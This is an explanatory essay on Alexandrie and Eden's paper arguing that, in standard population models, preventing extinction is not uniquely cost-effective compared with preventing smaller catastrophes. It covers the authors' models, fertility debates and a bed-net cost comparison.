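# Alexandrie and Eden on extinction-risk spending, and the question of spending now or later

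## What the paper is and which argument it examines

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out, for example through an asteroid, a pandemic, a nuclear war or a future technology. Some philosophers and donors think that anyone who cares equally about all generations should prioritize reducing this risk over every other good cause, because only extinction prevents everyone who would have lived afterwards from existing. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, checked that view against the models economists use to explain how many children people have. They found that extinction is not unique in the standard models. In most of them, a disaster that kills half of humanity can permanently reduce the population, and a donor who helps prevent such a disaster may do as much for the long run, per dollar, as one who helps prevent extinction.

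The paper came out in July 2023 as Working Paper No. 5-2023 of the Global Priorities Institute, or GPI, a research institute at the University of Oxford. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI*, the institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. The full title was *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models*. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, then included it as chapter 20 of their Oxford University Press collection on longtermism, roughly the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The chapter appeared on 18 August 2025, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares its title, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*

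The book version changed "Existential" in the title to "Extinction", which fits better. Existential risk usually also includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential without extinction, such as a lasting worldwide tyranny. Alexandrie and Eden do not model such cases. They consider how many people live and set aside how well those people live.

Alexandrie is a doctoral student in economics at the University of Zurich. Eden became a professor of economics there in July 2024, after posts at the World Bank and Brandeis University, according to the UBS Center's *Prof. Maya Eden* page.

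### A donor with no option to wait

A donor worried about extinction must choose which cause to fund and, separately, whether to give this year or invest the money and give a larger sum later. Alexandrie and Eden deal only with the first choice. In their model, the world's policymakers hold a fixed sum, *m*, and divide it once among the bad events they could try to avert. The donor then adds a little money somewhere. There is no second round in which unspent money could have earned interest, so the donor doesn't have the option of giving later.

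The paper considers time only when modelling the consequences of a catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden follow population through the generations afterwards. In one of their models parents save for their children, but the donor doesn't save money to spend later in any of them.

Alexandrie and Eden did not write a companion paper on timing for the Global Priorities Institute. The institute's complete list of its working papers, *All GPI working papers*, has one title under both their names. Eden has another paper there, on the social discount rate, without Alexandrie. "When Should an Effective Altruist Donate?" is by the philosopher William MacAskill.

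Alexandrie and Eden come closest to the question of whether to spend now or later in their sixth footnote, where they acknowledge leaving out the possibility that policymakers guess where the donor is going to give and shift their own spending in response. For this kind of problem they refer readers to Trammell (2021), *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, which models funders who discount the future at different rates and choose when to spend. They add that the worry may be less pressing if the donor pays for advocacy to persuade policymakers to move their funds, instead of paying for the work directly.

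### Counting every generation equally

The argument the paper examines starts from an ethical assumption, a zero rate of pure time preference. Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate, sets out the formula that most economists use to score a possible future:

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

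Here N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, c(t) is each person's consumption, u converts consumption into well-being, and Δ(t) is the weight on well-being at that date. A zero rate of pure time preference sets Δ(t) to 1 at every date. Even at a modest rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and there would be little case for putting extinction first.

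None of this stops anyone from discounting consumption, as Alexandrie and Eden point out in their first footnote. If people a century from now are richer, an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for people today, and an economist can mark the dollar down for that reason alone. The usual formula, the Ramsey rule, keeps the two reasons apart. In HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* it takes this form:

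SDR = ρ + ηg

SDR is the social discount rate, the rate at which a government marks down future consumption. The growth term is ηg, where g is the annual growth of consumption per head and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. The discount rate on well-being, ρ, includes pure time preference. If ρ is zero, growth is 2% a year and η is 1, the rule still gives a 2% discount rate on consumption. A dollar that reaches someone in a hundred years is then worth about 14 cents today because that person is about seven times as rich, even though their welfare counts in full.

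Greaves adds a caution that matters more for extinction than for most climate policy. The standard discussion takes the number of people as given. Anyone who uses the formula to compare a populated world with an empty one is committed to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so that an extra good life makes the world better. Alexandrie and Eden need something close to this view, and they state it as an assumption.

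### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument for putting extinction first comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared an outcome with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 99% of the people alive, and one in which it kills everyone. His original examples, quoted in the online article *Derek Parfit*, were peace and two nuclear wars of different sizes. Hardly anyone disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before, though a few philosophers do. Parfit asked whether the difference between the first and second outcomes is larger or smaller than the difference between the second and third.

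In a world of 8 billion people, the second outcome kills 7.92 billion more people than the first, and the third kills another 80 million. If we count only people now alive, the gap between the first two outcomes is ninety-nine times as large as the gap between the last two, and Parfit thought most people believe the first gap is larger. He disagreed because those last 80 million are also the possible ancestors of everyone who comes later, so the third outcome would end human history, while the second would interrupt it. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything up to now would fit into a fraction of a second.

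But this argument works only if the survivors rebuild. Suppose instead that the 80 million have only enough children to replace themselves, and humanity stays at 1% of its former size for as long as it would otherwise have lasted. Then the second outcome destroys 99% of both the present and the future, and extinction destroys only the remaining 1%. The first gap is again ninety-nine times the second, even with every generation counted equally. Parfit's conclusion therefore depends on a forecast about birth rates after a disaster as well as on ethics, and Alexandrie and Eden challenge the forecast.

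Alexandrie and Eden call the general line of thought the long-run argument. Other researchers have invoked it when estimating the value of preventing particular disasters. Matheny did so for asteroids in 2007, Ng for climate change in 2016, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie for pandemics in 2017. Alexandrie and Eden note that many measures against global catastrophes probably pass an ordinary cost-benefit test without any appeal to the far future. The long-run argument adds a ranking, with the measures that reduce extinction risk most at the top.

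### The two premises

To test that ranking, Alexandrie and Eden consider only what they call population-affecting interventions, which do good mainly by changing how many people, or years of life, there are. Some of these save lives, such as malaria nets and extinction prevention. Others save nobody in particular but could change the size of later generations, for example by shifting norms about family size or increasing the supply of natural resources.

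The long-run argument has two premises. P1 is that the value of a population-affecting intervention is roughly proportional to how much it adds to the expected long-run population. P2 is that an extra philanthropic dollar adds more to long-run population when spent on reducing extinction risk than on any other such intervention. If both are true, the extra dollar should go to reducing extinction risk.

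P1 rests on two claims. Generalized totalism is the claim that each additional good life adds the same amount of social value, whenever it takes place. Astronomical stakes is the claim that, in expectation, the great majority of all present and future lives will be good lives in the far future. In a 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill estimate the expected number of future lives at around 10²⁴. On that figure, changing the number of future people by one part in a hundred trillion would add or remove more people than are alive today.

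Both claims have serious opponents. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, has argued against astronomical stakes. Alexandrie and Eden note the counterarguments and then grant P1 for the rest of the paper. This is sensible, because someone who rejects totalism already has a reason to reject the long-run argument, but a donor who accepts all of the ethics still has to answer an objection about demography.

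So the argument depends entirely on P2, which also rests on two claims. The first, which Alexandrie and Eden call Recovery, is that any change in population short of extinction, whether a gain or a loss, is temporary and leaves long-run population where it would have been. If Recovery is true, a plague that kills a billion people does not change the size of humanity in the far future, and neither does a charity that saves a million children, because births and deaths eventually return the total to its old path. The second claim, Priority of saving lives, is that saving lives raises long-run population more cost-effectively than anything else, such as adding farmland.

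Together these are enough for P2. If the best intervention is one that saves lives (Priority of saving lives), and saving lives has no lasting effect on population size unless it prevents extinction (Recovery), then the best intervention is one that prevents extinction.

The argument does not need recovery in this strict form. In a later summary of the chapter, Alexandrie says that a partial recovery is the necessary condition. Suppose a disaster kills 10% of the people alive and the population then recovers halfway, so that the future holds 5% fewer people than it would have. Alexandrie and Eden's framework compares the share of all lives an event destroys with the share of current lives it destroys. By that measure, preventing extinction is still better than preventing this disaster. It stops being better only if the disaster reduces the number of future people by 10% or more.

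Alexandrie and Eden test the two supporting claims, Recovery and Priority of saving lives, in three models of population. Recovery fails in two of them, at least for disasters that kill people but leave everything else intact. In one of these models, social norms determine family size, and in the other, parents weigh having children against their own consumption. Recovery holds in the third, the Malthusian model, where a fixed stock of natural resources limits population. But Priority of saving lives is doubtful in that model, because a permanent addition to those resources would permanently raise the number of people they can support. This argument for P2 needs both claims, and none of the three models guarantees both.

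P2 could still be true without that support, because extinction prevention might be the best buy for some other reason, perhaps that governments neglect it so badly. Alexandrie and Eden therefore also need a way to compare the value of an extra dollar across different risks, and they look for a specific rival that does as well.

Alexandrie and Eden conclude that other work may be "equally or perhaps even more cost-effective" than work on extinction risk, a narrower claim than the paper's title may suggest. They do not argue that extinction-risk work is worth less than its advocates believe. Greaves and MacAskill estimated, for example, that $100 spent on biosecurity saves 200 million lives in expectation, nearly all of them in the future. Alexandrie and Eden quote that figure and do not argue for a lower one, but they think a donor may be able to match it by spending the $100 on something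 else.

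## How the model compares extinction with smaller catastrophes

A donor deciding whether to spend $100 on preventing extinction or a smaller disaster would normally need to know how likely each disaster is and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. Nobody knows these figures well. Alexandrie and Eden avoid needing them by making an assumption about how the world's policymakers already spend their money.

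### What an extra dollar achieves

The policymakers in the model care only about people who are alive now. Let U be the number of current lives, as a share of the number there would be without any disaster. With no disaster, U has the value U₀ = 1. A disaster that kills a quarter of humanity reduces U to 0.75. Disaster i has probability pᵢ and would leave U at Uᵢ, so the policymakers try to maximize the expected value

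(1 − Σpᵢ) · U₀ + Σpᵢ · Uᵢ

Policymakers can lower the probability of each disaster by spending money to avert it. Alexandrie and Eden write the probability of disaster i as pᵢ = Cᵢ(mᵢ), where mᵢ is the budget for averting it. More money always lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less, because policymakers fund the best projects first. The budgets must add up to the fixed total, m.

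Suppose the last dollar saves more people, in expectation, when it goes to pandemics than when it goes to asteroids. Policymakers could then do better by moving a dollar from asteroids to pandemics. They stop moving money only when the last dollar does equal good everywhere:

Cᵢ′(mᵢ*) · (Uᵢ − U₀) = λ for every disaster i

Here mᵢ* is the best budget for disaster i, Cᵢ′ is the change in the disaster's probability from one more dollar, and Uᵢ − U₀ is the change in current lives if the disaster happens. Both changes are negative, so their product, λ, is positive. It is the expected gain in current lives from the last dollar, and it is the same for every disaster.

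Suppose the last dollar spent against extinction lowers its probability by one in a trillion. Policymakers will then spend the last dollar against a disaster that would kill half of humanity only if it lowers that disaster's probability by twice as much, two in a trillion, because the disaster would kill half as many people.

Now a donor arrives who counts all lives, present and future. Let W be the number of all these lives, again as a share of the number without a disaster, so that W₀ = 1. The donor has too little money to change Cᵢ′ noticeably, and gains Cᵢ′(mᵢ*) · (Wᵢ − W₀) from a dollar against disaster i. The policymakers' condition gives Cᵢ′(mᵢ*) = λ/(Uᵢ − U₀). Substituting this in, we get

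donor's gain per dollar = λ · (Wᵢ − W₀)/(Uᵢ − U₀)

Since λ is the same for every disaster, the donor can rank the disasters by the fraction alone, which Alexandrie and Eden call the long-term value ratio. Because the future should contain far more people than the present, this ratio is roughly the percentage of future lives lost divided by the percentage of current lives lost.

Extinction takes both U and W from 1 to 0, so its ratio is (0 − 1)/(0 − 1) = 1. The disaster that kills half of humanity also has a ratio of 1 if it removes half of all future lives. In the made-up example, the donor's dollar then does equal good whether it prevents a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything or a two-in-a-trillion chance of losing half of everything. But if the smaller disaster removes only 5% of future lives, its ratio is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and a dollar spent preventing it does a tenth as much good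 as one spent preventing extinction.

An extra dollar from the donor does more good on some disasters than on others only because policymakers ignore the future. If they maximized W too, they would already have divided their spending so that an extra dollar did the same good on every disaster. The derivation also requires policymakers to spend something on every disaster, because the condition with λ need not hold for a disaster they neglect completely.

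Under Recovery the loss of population is temporary, so every disaster short of extinction has a ratio below 1. The ratio is lower when the population recovers faster and when humanity lasts longer afterwards. Suppose half of humanity dies, the population recovers steadily over 200 years, and humanity lasts a million years in total. On average a quarter of the population is missing for 200 of those million years, so the disaster removes about 0.005% of all lives. Its ratio is 0.0001, so a dollar spent on preventing extinction does 10,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on preventing this disaster.

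Whether a population recovers from a disaster depends on how many children the survivors have. Economists often assume that it will recover. For example, in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury), the Australian minister Andrew Leigh described ordinary disasters as ones after which populations "suffer, then rebuild".

### If half of humanity died

A very deadly pandemic would come close to a pure population shock, in which many people suddenly disappear and everything else stays the same. If half of all people disappeared, each surviving farmer would have twice as much land and each factory worker twice as many machines. Workers would be scarcer and each would produce more, so wages would rise, by about 26% under the production function in Alexandrie and Eden's appendix. The survivors would also be wealthier, because fewer people would own the same capital.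 Something like this seems to have happened in late medieval Europe, where ordinary people's living standards rose after the Black Death, though historians disagree about how good the period was for workers and how much of the improvement came from the loss of population.

In the social determinants model, none of this affects births. Couples aim for the family size their society considers normal, even when wages rise. If the norm is two children, the survivors have two children, and the population may grow or shrink but stays at half of what it would otherwise have been until the norm changes. A 50% loss today therefore remains 50% in the long run, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is the same for a disaster of any other size, so preventing extinction is neither better nor worse per dollar than preventing a disaster that kills one person in ten.

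The Malthusian model gives the opposite result. Before the disaster, natural resources limit the population and people have just enough children to replace themselves. Afterwards there is twice as much land for each survivor. Incomes rise, people can afford more children (the income effect), and births stay above replacement until the population is back at its old size. Because the recovery is complete, the ratio is below 1 and extinction deserves its special place. People in this model need not be poor, because Alexandrie and Eden use "Malthusian" for any model in which a natural resource limits the population, whatever standard of living people settle at. Malthus himself thought that people would always end up at subsistence.

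In Barro and Becker's (1989) *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth*, parents choose how many children to have, how much to consume and how much to leave as inheritance. The model has no fixed natural resource, and people can replace any capital they lose, so the population has no ceiling to return to. Richer survivors can still afford more children (the income effect). But the disaster has also raised wages, so parents give up more pay for each hour they spend on childcare, and some will work more and have fewer children (the substitution effect). The substitution effect could be large, since parents' time makes up well over half the total cost of a child in modern economies, according to Heckman's (2021) lecture notes on Becker's work.

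The population partly recovers if the income effect is stronger, but if the substitution effect is stronger, the survivors fail to replace themselves for a while and the loss grows. A disaster that kills 50% might then leave the population permanently 60% or 70% lower, making the ratio of permanent to initial loss 1.2 or 1.4. Preventing such a disaster would do more for the long run, per dollar, than preventing extinction.

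### The Barro-Becker calibration

To see which effect is stronger, Alexandrie and Eden put numbers into the model. Each person lives for one period of 25 years and has this utility:

uₜ = cₜ^σ + α · nₜ^(1−ε) · uₜ₊₁

Here cₜ is the person's own consumption, nₜ is the number of children per person and uₜ₊₁ is the utility of each child. Because the child's utility includes that of the grandchildren, and so on, parents care indirectly about the whole family line. The exponents σ and 1 − ε are both below 1, so each extra dollar and each extra child adds less than the one before. Parents also face a budget:

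wₜ + (1 + rₜ)kₜ = cₜ + nₜ(a + b·wₜ) + nₜ·kₜ₊₁

The left side is the parents' wages, wₜ, plus the capital they inherited, kₜ, with its return, rₜ. The right side is what they can spend this on, which is their own consumption, the cost of raising children and the capital they leave to each child. Raising a child takes a fixed amount of goods, a, and a fraction b of the parent's working time. The wages given up for that time, b·wₜ, rise with wₜ, which is how the substitution effect enters the model.

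Alexandrie and Eden take four parameters from Cordoba's *Children, Dynastic Altruism and the Wealth of Nations* (2015): σ = 0.3, ε = 0.288, a = 11.4 in the model's units, and b = 0.16, which means each child takes 16% of a parent's working time. Capital earns a third of total income and loses 72% of its value over a 25-year period, or about 5% a year. They assume no technological progress, on the hypothesis that new ideas eventually become so hard to find that knowledge stops growing. They choose α = 0.09 so that, without a disaster, each person has exactly one child and the population stays constant.

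α measures how much weight parents give to their children's utility when they decide how many to have. Its low value is consistent with weighing all generations equally, because the donor who evaluates the result still counts every generation in full.

After a disaster, the number of children per person moves away from one for some generations and then returns to it. The long-run population is therefore

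survivors × n₁ × n₂ × n₃ × …

where each n is the number of children per person in one generation. If the n's multiply to more than 1, the population has partly recovered. If they multiply to less than 1, the loss has grown. Nothing in the model later corrects a shortfall, because once births are back at replacement, a population of 2 billion is as stable as one of 8 billion.

In the calibration, the population partly recovers from disasters that kill less than about 13% of people. Above 13%, the substitution effect dominates and the loss grows, so the 50% disaster leads to a long-run loss of more than 50%. The ratio of long-run loss to initial loss is highest, just under 2.4, for a disaster that kills about 35%. In this model, such a disaster would permanently reduce the population by more than 80%, mostly because the survivors and their descendants would choose to have fewer children.

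The peak must fall somewhere in the middle, because no disaster can remove more than 100% of future people. The ratio can't exceed 2 for a 50% disaster, or about 1.01 for a 99% disaster, which is Parfit's second outcome. Preventing that outcome could therefore be at best about as cost-effective as preventing his third, extinction. The disasters that might be clearly more cost-effective to prevent than extinction are much smaller than the one he had in mind.

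Alexandrie and Eden take the calibration to show only that there could be disasters with a ratio above 1. They warn against any stronger conclusion because both the model and its parameters are uncertain. They are right to be cautious, because Cordoba used these parameters to measure how well-being had changed in 116 countries between 1970 and 2005, counting the number and lifespan of people's descendants, and not to predict birth rates after a catastrophe. The question is a normal one for the model, though, since Barro and Becker also used it to study shocks to the initial population and capital stock.

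The predictions of such models are also very sensitive to the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how willing people are to accept less consumption now in return for more later. Jones and Schoonbroodt (2007), in *Complements versus Substitutes and Trends in Fertility Choice in Dynastic Models*, found that faster productivity growth leads people to have more children when the elasticity is above 1 and fewer when it is below 1. Over the past two centuries, birth rates fell as economies grew, which fits an elasticity below 1. With a low elasticity, their version of the model accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in US birth rates since 1800.

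A σ of 0.3 implies an elasticity of about 1.4, which is in the range where the model gets this history wrong. Jones and Schoonbroodt's results suggest that a lower elasticity could change the 13% and 35% figures a lot. But they studied gradual changes in growth and mortality, in a version of the model without capital, so we can't infer from their results whether the figures would rise or fall.

### Disasters that also destroy capital

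Alexandrie and Eden have a second result that doesn't depend on any of these numbers. Suppose a nuclear war kills 50% of people and destroys 50% of the capital stock. Each survivor then has as much capital to work with as before. Under constant returns to scale, halving both workers and capital halves output, so output per person stays the same. Wages and the return on capital also stay the same, because both depend on capital per worker.

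The war doesn't change the parents' budget, which includes their own wages, wealth and costs but not the number of other people in the world. They have as many children as they would have had without the war, and so do their children. With no income effect to bring the population back and no substitution effect to shrink it further, the population stays 50% lower permanently and the ratio is 1, whatever the values of σ, ε, a and b. Scale could still matter if a smaller population made technological progress more slowly, but Alexandrie and Eden set that possibility aside.

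This is an all-factor shock, which destroys people and the other factors of production in the same proportion. The loss is also permanent in the social determinants model, where wages don't affect births. Alexandrie states in his summary of the chapter that in the Malthusian model, the loss is permanent only if the disaster also destroys natural resources in the same proportion. If a war kills half the people and destroys half the factories but leaves all the farmland usable, the survivors have twice as much land each, and in a Malthusian world their descendants will eventually fill it.

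| Model | Kills 50% of people, destroys nothing else | Destroys 50% of people and of all other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | Loss stays at 50%; ratio 1 | Loss stays at 50%; ratio 1 |
| Malthusian | Full recovery; ratio below 1 | Loss stays at 50%; ratio 1 |
| Barro-Becker, as calibrated | Loss grows beyond 50%; ratio between 1 and 2 | Loss stays at 50%; ratio 1 |

A ratio of 1 means only a tie with extinction prevention, but a tie is enough for the authors' argument against premise P2, which requires extinction prevention to beat every other use of the dollar.

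Few real disasters would destroy people and capital in exactly equal shares, though. If a war killed 50% of people and destroyed 40% of the capital, each survivor would have 20% more capital than before. In the Barro-Becker model, this is equivalent to an all-factor shock of 40% followed by a pandemic that kills about 17% of those who remain. The first part of the loss is permanent whatever the parameters are. The effect of the second part depends on the balance between the income and substitution effects, and therefore on the uncertain calibration. The result that needs no calibration applies fully only when the shares are equal, but it still covers most of the damage when they are close.

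Wars and asteroids kill people and destroy capital, so Alexandrie and Eden infer that the long-run loss may be roughly proportional to the initial one. Pandemics leave capital intact, so the long-run loss could be disproportionately small or large. In their calibration, a pandemic that kills 10% of people reduces the long-run population less than a war that destroys 10% of both people and capital. But at 35%, the pandemic is worse, reducing the long-run population by more than 80%, compared with 35% for the war. They therefore suggest that anyone assessing the long-term harm of a possible catastrophe should estimate how much capital and how many natural resources it would destroy, as well as how many people it would kill.

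## Where critics and the authors disagree

The main dispute about the paper is whether the Malthusian model, the only one of the three that still gives extinction special importance, will ever describe humanity again. Alexandrie and Eden think it describes the present poorly. Since the industrial revolution, people have learned to get so much more out of the same land that natural resources no longer limit the population. Birth rates have also fallen as people got richer, whereas the model predicts that they would rise.

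### Will large families take over?

Some people have more children than others, and children tend to resemble their parents. One critic argued that, over hundreds of generations, this must favour large families so strongly that, unless something stopped people from having children, the population could not stay far below what the planet can support. The critic saw little reason to take the paper's other two models seriously over 100,000 years or more.

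Collins and Page made a forecast along these lines in 2019. As Hanson explains in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, they assumed that birth rates would otherwise level off near replacement and that family size has a heritability of 0.3. In their forecast, world fertility starts to rise around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without heritability. Hanson is doubtful, partly because he sees no sign of such a reversal during the centuries when ancient Greece and Rome declined.

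Alexandrie answered the critic with a paper by Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. They model a population with two types of women. High-fertility women have F daughters each, where F is above 1, and a share p of those daughters grow up to be high-fertility women too. If the daughters of low-fertility women always have low fertility themselves, the whole population eventually shrinks whenever

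p · F < 1

So a group can have large families and still shrink, because too many of its children leave. This can also happen when some daughters switch the other way. In one of their examples, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom also become high-fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to high fertility. This population shrinks by a little over 1% per generation.

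But if 82% of the high-fertility daughters in the example followed their mothers, instead of 80%, the same equations would give a growing population. The model therefore shows that selection can fail to bring growth back, but not how likely that is.

The evidence on birth rates so far favours Alexandrie's side. Arenberg and colleagues looked at 48 mostly poorer countries, which have about 60% of the world's births, and found falling family sizes in all but two. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and found that family sizes fell in every group. In the United States, religious women still have more children than non-religious women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s.

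Kaufman (2023), in *Perpetually Declining Population?*, thinks averages like these could hide the selection that matters. Before reliable contraception, a desire for sex was enough to produce children, so selection for wanting children was weak. Contraception has made that selection stronger. Each large group in the data includes people who want children very much and people who don't, so the former could be becoming more common within every group while culture lowers the average. Kaufman suggests studying twins to find out. He also admits that biology might lead people to have one child instead of none but have little effect beyond that, which would not be enough to stop the decline.

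In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) expect the population to grow eventually. In their model, parents choose how many children to have and how much effort to put into passing on their way of life. Religious groups that have large families and lose few members become a larger share of the population, until the total population grows. Their simulation of the world runs for ten generations, so the result depends on whether these groups maintain their birth rates and retain their children. Arenberg and colleagues' data give a reason to doubt that the birth rates will last. The fall in the share of Americans who call themselves religious, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, also casts doubt on whether the children will stay.

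No country with a low birth rate has yet had a lasting recovery. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) count the children women have over their lifetimes, because yearly birth rates can jump when people only change when they have children. Where this lifetime number has fallen low, it has not rebounded. Yearly rates sometimes rise, but *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports that the rises rarely last. Its historical tests include 60 cases in which a population started below 1.5 births per woman and had a higher rate fifteen years later. In 51 of them, the rate has since dropped below that higher level, and in 31 it is now lower than at the start.

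This evidence covers less than a century, but the critic was talking about 100,000 years. Alexandrie replied that humanity may not last that long. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, the chance of surviving 100,000 years is about 0.004% (0.99^1000). He added that he was very uncertain about the long run and that Eden might not share his view.

The reply is weaker if selection works faster than that. Suppose selection needs 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. At the same 1% risk per century, humanity has a 60% chance of lasting long enough to recover. If a disaster killed half of humanity and the population stayed at half its normal size for 5,000 years before returning to its old path, the disaster would remove about 20% of expected future lives. The long-term value ratio would be 0.4, so a dollar spent on preventing extinction would do two and a half times as much good as one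 spent on preventing this disaster. That advantage is far smaller than the 10,000-fold one that comes from a 200-year recovery and a million-year future.

### Fewer people at a time, or fewer people ever

A smaller population does not always mean that fewer people ever live. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, points out that if new ideas come from people, half as many people will make discoveries about half as fast. The same number of people then live before any given invention, but over twice as many years.

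Kuruc is writing about population size in general, but his reasoning also applies to a disaster that kills half of humanity. If an asteroid is going to end human history on a fixed date, a permanently halved population means half as many future lives. If a dangerous invention is going to end it, the smaller population takes twice as long to develop that invention, so about as many people live before the end as would have without the disaster. In that case, the ratio for the disaster would be close to zero even though the population never recovered, and extinction prevention would come out far ahead. The answer depends on how much of the risk comes with each passing year and how much comes with new technology.

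Spears and Geruso (2023) warn in *With a Whimper* that depopulation could also leave too few people to survive a threat that a larger population would withstand. According to Kaufman, they project that a birth rate of 1.66 children per woman would leave about 560 million people within 300 to 600 years. If a disaster made the population that small sooner, its long-run harm would include some of the harm of extinction.

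### Machine labour and digital populations

Resource limits could return without any change in how many children people want. Alexandrie and Eden say that artificial intelligence might make machine labour and capital grow rapidly until energy or land ran short. A loss of population would then be temporary, as in the Malthusian model. They add in a footnote that such futures, even if unlikely, may contain most of the value and so could dominate the expected total.

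That footnote is a major concession. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a future with a trillion people and a 1% chance of one with a trillion trillion. Practically all of the expected lives are in the unlikely future, so a donor who maximizes expected lives will care mostly about what happens there.

David Thorstad and his critics disagree about the same issue. Thorstad's blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* argues that common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated, and one of his reasons is that demographers expect the population to decline. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that a 1% chance that humanity tries to create as many people as possible lowers the estimate only a hundredfold, which makes little difference to a number like 10⁵². He also thinks there is a reasonable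 chance that advanced AI will bring the risk of extinction close to zero, and that happy digital minds could exist in huge numbers.

His arithmetic is right, but small probabilities of enormous payoffs determine his conclusion, and not everyone who counts future generations equally will accept that. One reader commented that his argument also makes the case for reducing risk depend on a technology that can remove nearly all other risks.

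Even for a donor who accepts these numbers, disasters short of extinction may matter too. A disaster that killed half of humanity and left the survivors permanently unable to build such machines would remove almost all of the expected future lives, and its ratio would be close to 2. So the donor also needs to know whether technology would recover, which none of the paper's three population models covers.

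### If resources do limit the population

If resource limits return, Alexandrie and Eden see a different rival to preventing extinction, which is preventing the permanent loss of arable land. When arable land determines how many people can live, permanently destroying 1% of it permanently reduces the population by 1%. They give preventing such a loss a ratio of 1, the same as preventing extinction.

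Their more speculative example is space settlement. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so each year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Alexandrie and Eden cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity loses access to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per cent of the reachable universe for each year it delays setting out. If the number of galaxies eventually limits the population, leaving a year earlier would increase the number of future people by the same percentage.

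Spending on distant galaxies would do little for anyone alive today, so the ratio's denominator would be tiny and the ratio could be far above 1. But the ratio does not apply to causes that policymakers neglect completely, and Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that policymakers would spend on distant galaxies only if they cared at least a little about the far future.

We can compare the two causes directly, without the ratio. Starting to settle space a year earlier is worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction by one in five billion. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for biosecurity implies that this much risk reduction costs about $100 million, so the earlier start would be the better buy only if it cost less than that. Nobody knows what the earlier start would cost, though Alexandrie and Eden note that earlier writers generally found extinction prevention much more cost-effective.

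Ord's chapter in the same book as Alexandrie and Eden's helps explain why such comparisons go wrong. He distinguishes an advancement, in which humanity reaches every milestone a year earlier but still ends on the same date, from a true speed-up. The value of an advancement does not grow with the length of humanity's future, so it usually can't compete with reducing existential risk. A speed-up can, because its value grows with both the length of the future and how good that future is. Either does harm if it also brings forward the end of humanity.

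Reaching more galaxies resembles a speed-up in this respect, because the extra resources would support more people for as long as humanity lasted. It is therefore a possible competitor, but one year's gain is only one part in five billion.

Other rivals do not depend on population. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue that people can also shape the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. For example, a population might fully recover from a war but still live for a very long time under the government that won it.

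### The bed-net calculation

Alexandrie and Eden also propose a way to increase the population that a donor could in principle pay for now. Malaria bed nets save a life for about $5,000, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. To be sure that the increase is permanent in the Barro-Becker model, the donor must also add one person's share of the world's capital.

They estimate that share from world output, which is about $12,000 per person. A third of it, $4,000, is income from capital. If capital has to earn 10% a year, half to cover wear and half as a return, then

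capital per person = $4,000 / 0.10 = $40,000

The full cost is therefore $45,000 per life. The capital must go to the people whose lives the nets save, and it must come from money that someone would otherwise have consumed. At that price, $100 pays for about 0.0022 of a life. In a world of 8 billion people with 10²⁴ future lives to come, a permanent increase of that proportion gives

0.0022 × 10²⁴ / (8 × 10⁹) = 2.75 × 10¹¹ future lives

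Greaves and MacAskill's figure for $100 spent on biosecurity is 2 × 10⁸, so bed nets with capital are estimated to be more than a thousand times better. Alexandrie and Eden call this result astonishing and warn readers not to take it literally. The result assumes that the Barro-Becker model holds forever, even though cloning or mind uploading could change how people reproduce. They offer it only to show that another use of money might rival extinction prevention.

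The comparison looks different if we compare the options by cost per current life saved, a calculation the paper does not include. If $100 spent on biosecurity saves 2 × 10⁸ out of 10²⁴ future lives, it must lower the chance of extinction by 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 8 billion people alive now, that reduction saves an expected 0.0000016 current lives, which works out to about $62 million per life.

| Use of $100 | Future lives gained | Cost per current life saved |
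|---|---|---|
| Bed nets plus capital | 2.75 × 10¹¹ | $45,000 |
| Biosecurity | 2 × 10⁸ | about $62 million |
| Asteroid detection | 3 × 10⁵ | about $42 billion |

The whole advantage of bed nets comes from the last column. Bed nets with capital and extinction prevention both have a ratio of 1, so they would tie if policymakers divided their money as the paper's main model assumes. The thousandfold gap is therefore inconsistent with that assumption.

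This does not make the calculation inconsistent, because it estimates the benefit directly, without the assumption. Alexandrie and Eden introduce the calculation partly in case policymakers do not behave as modelled. But if governments leave gaps this large, a donor can't use the ratio alone to decide where to give.

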